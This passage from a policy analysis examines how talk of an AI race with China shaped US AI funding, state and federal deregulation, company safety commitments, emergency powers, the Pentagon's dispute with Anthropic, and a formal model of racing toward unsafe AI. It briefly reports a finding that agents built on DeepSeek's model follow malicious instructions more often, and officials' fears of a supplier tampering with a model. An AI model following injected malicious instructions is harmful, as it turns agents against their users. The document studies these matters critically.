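| NSCAI: $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by fiscal 2026 | About $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, against a target of $16 billion | Weak; spending was already rising |
| NSCAI: a technology foundation and regional clusters | A directorate inside the NSF and authorised hubs, in 2022 | Moderate for race language, weaker for the commission itself |
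| NSCAI: $8 billion a year for defence AI research by 2025 | Pentagon requests rose from about $800 million (2021) to $1.8 billion (2024) | Weak to moderate; concern about China is a stated reason for defence spending generally |
| White House: cut the NSF to $3.9 billion in fiscal 2026 | Congress appropriated about $8.75 billion | Weak; Congress had refused such cuts before |
| White House: cut the NIH to $27.5 billion in fiscal 2026 | Congress appropriated about $48.7 billion | Very weak |
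| Genesis order: agencies to direct research towards AI | Over $5 billion in commitments, with no new appropriation identified | Moderate for redirecting money, weak for adding any |
| White House: $1.2 billion for an AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027 | Both chambers rejected it; a Senate draft allows about $467.8 million for Genesis work | Weak so far; the budget is unfinished |

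## Whether safety rules and company commitments were weakened

American officials and AI companies have dropped or loosened several safety commitments since 2023, often while warning about a race. The race was only one of several reasons for most of the government decisions, and sometimes people added it afterwards. Companies have more openly cited competition as a reason, but mostly competition with other AI companies rather than with China.

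### The regulation sacrifice

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that fear of falling behind leads each country to remove rules that might slow its own AI companies, and that this makes every country less safe. The belief behind this, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", is that a month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win first and regulate later.

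Weakening safety rules to get ahead in AI makes sense only if a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow companies down enough to matter, and being first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead, citing Stanford University's AI Index. On a public ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Leads in AI do seem to be short, but people can draw opposite conclusions from this. If a lead lasts only a few months, a rule that delays a release by three months could erase it. Whether that matters depends on what a country could do with a lead that short.

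Abiri relies mostly on evidence from other industries to address whether rules slow companies down. After Congress gave the US drug regulator more money and fixed deadlines, its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be costly, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank financial reforms added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs. Abiri also presents a survey of investors as early evidence about AI rules, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the survey concerned digital assets, which usually means cryptocurrencies. The examples show that regulation need not slow an industry much, but a particular AI rule still might.

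The "mutual" part of the claim has the least support. In July 2023 China's regulators published their final rules on generative AI, without the blanket licensing that an earlier draft proposed. Abiri treats this as a Chinese version of the regulation sacrifice, but concedes that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial. Three months later President Biden signed an order that added AI rules in the United States, so China was not copying American deregulation.

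The Chinese rules also remained fairly strict. Companies still had to pass a security assessment before releasing a model to the public, and Abiri reports that this delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months. In Europe, the governments that delayed AI rules seem to have worried more about business than about a rival's weapons. British ministers postponed an AI bill because they feared scaring off investors, according to Abiri. When the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay its rules for high-risk AI, it mainly cited late technical standards and costs to companies.

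### The repeal of Biden's order

Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government, as Defense One (2024) reported. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda. The reasons he gave there concerned diversity programmes, open borders and climate policy. He did not mention China, and AI appears only in the title of Biden's order.

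DeepSeek released R1 on the same day. A week later, as Nvidia's shares fell, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that R1 showed Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO". Sacks said the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)"

R1 cannot explain the repeal of Biden's AI order, because Trump had been promising it for more than a year. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel the order and to stop people from using AI to censor Americans, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican platform of July 2024 said the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Sacks was also partly wrong about China, which already had its security assessments, while Biden had required companies to report their tests but not to wait for approval. However, the Chinese assessments mostly cover political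 content, so they are weak evidence that China checks models for the dangers Biden had in mind.

An earlier version of the China argument may have had some influence. Fortune (2024) reported that Marc Andreessen, explaining his support for Trump on a podcast, worried that the United States would "hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China went ahead. His business partner Ben Horowitz said the two had discussed the Republican proposals with Trump at a dinner. But Trump had made his promise months before the podcast.

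Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made "global AI dominance" official policy. It told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind anything that hindered this goal. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), said Biden's requirements would "threaten American technological leadership". Abiri says this explicitly tied deregulation to outpacing China, but neither document names China.

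Race language therefore helped justify what the administration did after the repeal, but there is little sign that it caused the repeal. Trump cancelled 77 other orders and would almost certainly have cancelled this one anyway. The repeal had an immediate effect. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, told Fortune (2025) that agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies before Trump signed the second order.

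### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic dangers, be able to shut them down, and hire outside auditors every year. Transformer reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Other opponents argued that it would drive companies out of California or burden people who build on free models.

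Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. He said smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He did not mention China, and the only race he mentioned was the "race to regulate" a young technology.

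Politicians don't always give their real reasons, and the warnings about China may have made it easier for a Democratic governor to side with the industry. But Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 exactly a year after the veto makes this less likely. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. If fear of China had been behind the veto, Newsom should have been more reluctant to regulate in 2025, after DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment".

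SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, however. It leaves out the earlier bill's yearly audits and shutdown requirement, so the campaign against that bill may have led legislators to ask for less. The companies' general opposition could have had the same effect without any mention of China.

### Attempts to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. According to Abiri, supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who proposed removing it, said that the ban could let big technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Senators who voted to remove it may still have believed that the country was in a race with China.

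The administration published its AI Action Plan three weeks later. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the plan's aim as American supremacy in the race with China. Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative in the preamble (quoted in *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*, Washington Examiner). Under the plan, agencies were to find and repeal regulations that could slow AI, including environmental ones, and to consider a state's AI rules when giving out federal money.

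The race was clearly a stated reason for these instructions. But Trump had already repealed the main federal safety requirement, so the plan did more to threaten environmental and state rules than federal testing of AI models. It even called for more testing in some areas. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists evaluations, biosecurity and research on how models reach their answers (interpretability).

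In November 2025 Republicans in Congress again tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress left the idea out of that year's defence bill. Trump argued that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race" (ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*). On 11 December he signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

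In the order, Trump wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies could not win under "cumbersome regulation". He also gave reasons unrelated to China, arguing that fifty sets of rules are hard for start-ups to follow and that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models or regulating beyond their borders. A president who wanted to help AI companies could have signed the same order for those reasons alone.

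The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. It did not stop states from legislating. Later that month, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI similar to SB 53. According to a count cited by ASIS International, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025.

Colorado did weaken its law. In 2024 the state passed an act to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. Trump singled it out for criticism in his order, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly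 on telling people when a company uses AI. The privacy group EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

This is the clearest case of a state retreating under pressure from an administration that gave the race as a reason. But Polis had misgivings when he signed the original act, and Colorado postponed it in August 2025, months before the order. The state would probably have softened the act anyway, though perhaps later or by less.

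Neither the order nor later proposals had led to a federal statute by the end of November 2026. The White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to override state law.

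Bills in Congress have moved towards more safety rules. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

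States could not have added their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. But on 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stronger state laws would survive. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves this version's chances there. A campaign that began with a ten-year ban on state rules could therefore end with a federal requirement for audits.

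### What companies promised before and after

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all rewritten promises that once restrained them.

| Company | Earlier text | Later text | Rival the company had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2018: no AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025: no list of forbidden uses; human oversight and respect for international law and human rights | Countries that are not democracies |
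| OpenAI | December 2023: release a model only if its remaining risk is "medium" or lower | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Any other leading developer |
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safeguards are not ready, with an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI programme | October 2024: might lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones | A rogue state in 2023, any other leading developer in 2024 |
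| Anthropic | The same promise to pause | February 2026: no general promise to pause alone; regular risk reports and public safety goals | Other AI companies |

Of the three, only Google gave rivalry between countries as the main reason for its change. In February 2025 two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote of a "global competition" for leadership in AI and said that "democracies should lead". They argued that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

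There was also a commercial reason that they did not give. Google had made its 2018 promise after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. In the last months of 2024, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had each announced that they would make their AI available for defence work, so Google risked losing contracts to them. Google might have dropped the promise even if China had no AI industry. (Anthropic kept some limits on military use, which later led to a dispute with the Pentagon.)

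OpenAI's clause applies if any other developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, the company wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

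OpenAI had proposed a different response to the same problem in its 2018 charter. It worried that the final stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and help it.

OpenAI talked about China much more when it wanted something from the government than in its own safety rules, which prepared for a careless rival of any nationality. In March 2025, a month before it published the new clause, it warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that OpenAI also argued that state laws could undermine national security.

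Anthropic also broadened the conditions under which it might loosen its limits. In 2023 it said it might do so if something like a rogue state was about to cause a catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. By October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another company failed to take precautions. Anthropic argued that doing so would then add little to the danger, and promised that if it lowered them, it would press the American government for regulation.

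In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy said that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

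Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped that governments would turn promises like its own into rules for everyone, but said that policymakers had come to put competitiveness first. This is the best evidence that race language in Washington weakened a company's safety commitment, because the company itself gave this political shift as part of its reason. But the explanation is convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models, and Anthropic had helped to spread the language. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

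OpenAI and Anthropic gave competition as a reason for changing their safety commitments, but China's part in that competition is small. The companies would compete for customers, investors and researchers even if no politician had mentioned a race with China. A government that was not worried about China could plausibly have made safety rules for all of them, which would have made it easier for Anthropic to keep its promise. But Congress has often failed to regulate technology companies when China was not the issue.

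### Security as a reason for testing

Some of the same language has supported safety rules. Biden based the requirement to share test results on a Korean War-era law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. In 2024 the Democrats called for regulation and warned of "a race to the bottom, where countries hostile to democratic values shape our future". Their candidate, Kamala Harris, promised that "America, not China" would win the competition for the century (GZERO Media). Anthropic cited national security when it asked the Trump administration to strengthen the government's ability to assess any powerful AI system.

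The Trump administration kept the government's testing body but renamed it in June 2025, from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. But the centre kept its job of testing models, with companies' agreement, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the Action Plan gave it more such work.

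Rivalry with China even gave the centre a new reason to test AI models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. The finding was useful for safety, and it also helped promote American companies.

Testing for national security is narrower than the testing Biden wanted. The Action Plan told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risks. American companies can also refuse the centre's tests, whereas Biden had required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. The government kept much of its ability to find dangerous capabilities but gave up a way of making companies disclose them.

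Competition does not always prevent restraint. Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In November 2026 OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. The two companies were still competing with each other, and Chinese models were only months behind.

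A company can easily say that it might slow down, however, and a later release does not necessarily mean slower development. The company could keep using its strongest model for its own research while fewer outsiders could examine it. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem when it said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### A less careful rival

Supporters of looser rules can reply that falling behind would itself be dangerous. If the United States slows down, a country that cares less about safety could build the most powerful AI and decide how the world uses it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a post quoted by Transformer, wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was allowing another country to set the world's standard. Anthropic makes much the same argument about companies.

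This is a serious argument that people who value safety can accept, but it works only if the rule makes a large difference to who leads. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 2 per cent if the United States leads and keeps a certain safety rule, 3 per cent if it leads without the rule, and 10 per cent if a careless rival leads. If the United States has a 70 per cent chance of leading with the rule, the overall risk is 4.4 per cent. Dropping the rule makes the world safer only if it raises the chance of leading above 80 per cent. If American leadership without the rule carried a 6 per cent risk, dropping the rule would increase the overall risk even if it guaranteed that the United States would lead.

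These numbers are invented, but people who make the argument rarely offer any of their own. They would need to estimate how much delay a rule causes, how likely that delay is to change who leads, and how much more careful the leader would be than its rival.

The calculation also assumes that only the leader can cause a disaster. If Chinese models are a few months behind, both countries will soon have about equally dangerous systems. An American lead could still help if companies used the extra months to test their models or develop protections that others could copy. But a country that drops its safety rules to gain a lead, and doesn't restore them because it wants to keep that lead, never uses the extra time this way.

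China may also be more careful than Bessent assumes. It required assessments before release when the United States did not, although these largely concerned political content. Bessent's argument would be more convincing with evidence that Chinese developers ignore the dangers that American companies test for.

Anthropic says the world is safer with careful developers at the front, but each time a careful company relaxes its rules to stay there, it becomes more like the rivals it was supposed to improve on. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless competitor limits this, although OpenAI may lower its standards again if that competitor does. Rules that apply to every company would avoid this problem within one country. American companies, for example, could keep their promises without losing customers to a less careful American rival.

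The argument is strongest against a long pause by one country or company, which could easily change who leads. It is weak against a law such as SB 53, because publishing a safety plan takes little time and the leading developers already did so.

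## From wartime language to emergency and military powers

In September 2025 President Trump signed an order letting the Defense Department call itself the Department of War, but the name gave it no new legal powers. The government needs a law that allows it to claim a factory's output, shorten an environmental review or blacklist a supplier. Such laws usually require an official to find that a condition exists, such as a shortage or a risk of sabotage. Talk of an AI race matters legally only if it helps to establish that condition or persuades judges and legislators not to question the finding.

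Since 2023, American officials have used or threatened to use five such laws in connection with AI. Only one lists war as a trigger, and it also applies in peacetime.

| Law | What triggers it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, 1950 | A finding that an action serves national defence, which the act defines broadly | Putting government orders first, directing supplies, requiring companies to provide information |
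| National Emergencies Act, 1976 | A presidential declaration | Using emergency powers in other laws, which the president must name |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c), 1935 | War, or an emergency such as a shortage of electricity | Ordering power plants to run |
| Section 3252 of the armed forces code, 2011 | A risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Excluding a supplier from contracts for such systems |
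| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 | A risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product | Excluding a supplier, with notice only afterwards if the matter is urgent |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act soon after the Korean War began. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI relied on the act's power to collect information, which the government normally uses to survey industries that supply the military. The order covered any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold no publicly known model had reached at the time. These companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests.

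Biden used a wartime law for oversight, and he probably needed it. Leading AI companies had made voluntary promises to the White House that July, but no other statute clearly let the president demand test results from a company that wasn't selling to the government. Critics objected that Congress had meant the act to keep the military supplied, not to regulate software. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order.

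In February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the same act for nearly the opposite purpose, to make Anthropic supply its AI without restrictions on use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The act might not have allowed this. Its regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were among those terms. Hegseth did not carry out the threat.

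### The energy emergency

Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, citing, among other reasons, the electricity that new technology would need. In the declaration, he told agencies to use their emergency procedures for energy permits. Three days later he told the World Economic Forum that he would use the declaration to get power plants for AI data centres approved quickly. That April the Interior Department cut its most thorough environmental reviews, which can take two years, to about 28 days.

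The declaration covered coal, oil, gas and nuclear power but left out wind and solar. This is odd if the problem was a shortage of electricity for AI, because developers can build solar farms faster than most other power plants. The administration seems to have wanted to help its preferred fuels anyway, and demand from AI gave it another argument.

Some of the powers did not depend on the declaration. From May 2025 the Energy Department used section 202(c), which requires only that the department itself find an emergency, to keep a Michigan coal plant running past its planned closing date. Trump had told the department in April to use this power more, citing demand from AI data centres among other reasons. His July order to speed up data centre permits relied mainly on ordinary powers, such as exemptions from environmental review and the use of federal land. The declaration's main legal effect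 was therefore to shorten reviews of energy projects, many of which had little to do with AI.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a memorandum dated 9 January, Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

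AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system does what people intend. Hegseth did not define the word or give evidence for the comparison. A commander whose enemy already uses AI in battle might reasonably accept a poorly tested tool, but an office choosing software in peacetime usually has time to test it. Treating every decision as a wartime one ignores this important difference.

The memorandum required the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that met monthly could waive "non-statutory requirements", and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the obstacles. In a speech reported by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress".

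Hegseth claimed the power to waive only "non-statutory" rules, not laws. The department made these rules, so it could waive them without any talk of war. The wartime language may still affect how officials decide doubtful cases, and some important restraints are only department rules. One is Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons. The memorandum does not mention the directive, but it requires officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy.

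Hegseth also ordered officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic had already refused such a clause.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Hegseth's wartime memorandum extended this demand to every supplier, but it came later and so cannot have caused the original demand.

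Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions and kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have prevented the surveillance Anthropic feared. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier.

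The department's main reason was that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested that the department call them in real time to ask for exceptions. Having to do so during a battle could get people killed. Michael also worried that Anthropic might alter the model, and cited an executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports linked the executive's questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

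NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If so, the two limits would have had little immediate effect, and the disagreement was mostly about who should decide.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic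 loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. Even if a supplier is most dangerous when the military depends on it, as officials could argue, a department that expected sabotage would hardly want to force that supplier to keep working for it. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

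### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used both supply-chain laws. The California court heard the challenge to his use of section 3252, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to his use of the 2018 act.

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the section 3252 designation. The court wrote that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests every new version. Government lawyers no longer disputed this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. The court replied that many suppliers could do the same. It concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that no urgency justified acting before the company could respond. The government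 conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the 2018 act does not require a hostile motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the act was aimed at deception, not at a company that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying and being labelled a threat.

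The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because section 3252 refers to an "adversary" and the 2018 act to "any person". The courts did disagree about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, since he would presumably have dropped the threat if Anthropic had accepted. But the refusal doesn't explain why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from private companies. The California court was reviewing those wider measures, so each court may have been right about the actions it reviewed.

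In Washington, the claim of urgency helped the government. The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against interference with the supply of AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September it accepted that the need to move quickly had allowed the department to hear Anthropic's objections after making the designation. The judges' reasons included the war and a claim about a particular supplier, but not the AI race.

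Both sides agreed that the government could have stopped buying from Anthropic without making any of these claims. The designation also kept the company out of other firms' defence contracts. The government said ordinary purchasing rules could not do this well enough, but the California court pointed out that those rules already limit the use of banned subcontractors. The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government, accepting that a "clean break" avoided a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. The designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers said it would not stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the department.

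On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision on the request by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now the designation under the 2018 act stands, but the other designation does not.

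### Who accepted the emergency

A securitizing move succeeds only if its audience accepts it, and Congress has mostly let these claims stand. In February 2025 the Senate voted 52–47 against ending the energy emergency, although fifteen states later challenged it in court. Hegseth's notice to congressional committees about Anthropic lacked the required discussion of milder measures, and the committees did not ask for more information. Their silence is weak evidence of whether members believed him, since Congress often leaves such disputes to the courts.

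Companies had more immediate reasons to go along. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of working with it. A company may drop Claude because it fears losing government contracts, without believing that Claude is dangerous. If such compliance counted as acceptance, any government that can punish refusal would pass the theory's test too easily.

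Where people could speak more freely, most of those who took a public position sided with Anthropic. Technology trade groups, former heads of the armed services, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting it in the D.C. Circuit. So did Leon Panetta, who warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" when he was Defense Secretary. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists one brief supporting the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. People who file briefs are not a representative sample of the public, and voters have had no direct say. Democrats won the House in November, but that election was about many other things.

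Parts of the executive branch did not act as if they believed the claim either. In April 2026, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

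## How talk of a race affects the rival

American politicians mostly talk about an AI race to persuade other Americans, but Chinese officials hear them too. Critics fear such talk could start the race the politicians describe. Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, calls the idea of a zero-sum arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy", according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

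The argument has four steps. The American government announces that it is in a race with China and must win. Chinese leaders take this as a plan to dominate their country, even if the speaker only wanted a bigger budget or fewer regulations. Chinese scientists and officials who favour limits on AI then lose influence, because colleagues can accuse them of helping the United States. China spends more and becomes more secretive, and Americans take this as proof that they were right.

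American talk of a race could push China into one even if the talk began as an honest mistake about China's aims. The process could also stop at any step, since Chinese leaders might dismiss American speeches as domestic politics, or the people who favour limits might never have had much influence. If China was already racing before Americans said so, the warning was correct. Critics therefore need evidence that China was not racing at first and that American language changed its course.

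### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, models mathematically how rivalry could make AI more dangerous. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

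Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but the second team limits how careful the leader can be. The leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by enmity, capped at 1.

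| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, the second team would have to cut its safety level to just under 0.2 to overtake a leader with a level of 0.4. It would then have about a 20 per cent chance of success, worth 0.2 to it. If it lets the leader win, there is a 40 per cent chance that the leader's AI works, which the second team values at 0.5, so losing is also worth 0.2 and overtaking gains it nothing. But if the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the second team could win with a level of almost 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would expect from losing, so the leader stops at 0.4.

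Hostile language could increase the danger by raising enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the danger here depends on how the second team feels about losing. If the United States leads, American safety depends on how bad an American victory looks to China. A president can make it look worse by promising "global dominance" or better by offering to share the benefits.

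Language could also change how large the lead seems. A leader that wrongly believes its lead is 0.1, perhaps because commentators keep announcing Sputnik moments, will choose a safety level of 0.2 when its true lead would have allowed 0.4. If the leader instead overestimates its lead as 0.4, it will choose 0.8, and a better-informed rival will overtake it by choosing almost 0.6. The leader then loses, but the chance of disaster falls to about 40 per cent.

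This fits the paper's surprising result that the danger is lowest when no team knows anybody's capabilities, including its own. Suppose two teams have enmity 0.5 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.4. The paper's formulas give a 60 per cent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, and 73 per cent if both know their own and each other's. With five teams that all know one another's capabilities and their own, the chance is 87 per cent. Even accurate reports about a rival's progress can therefore be dangerous, as can a race among several companies in one country.

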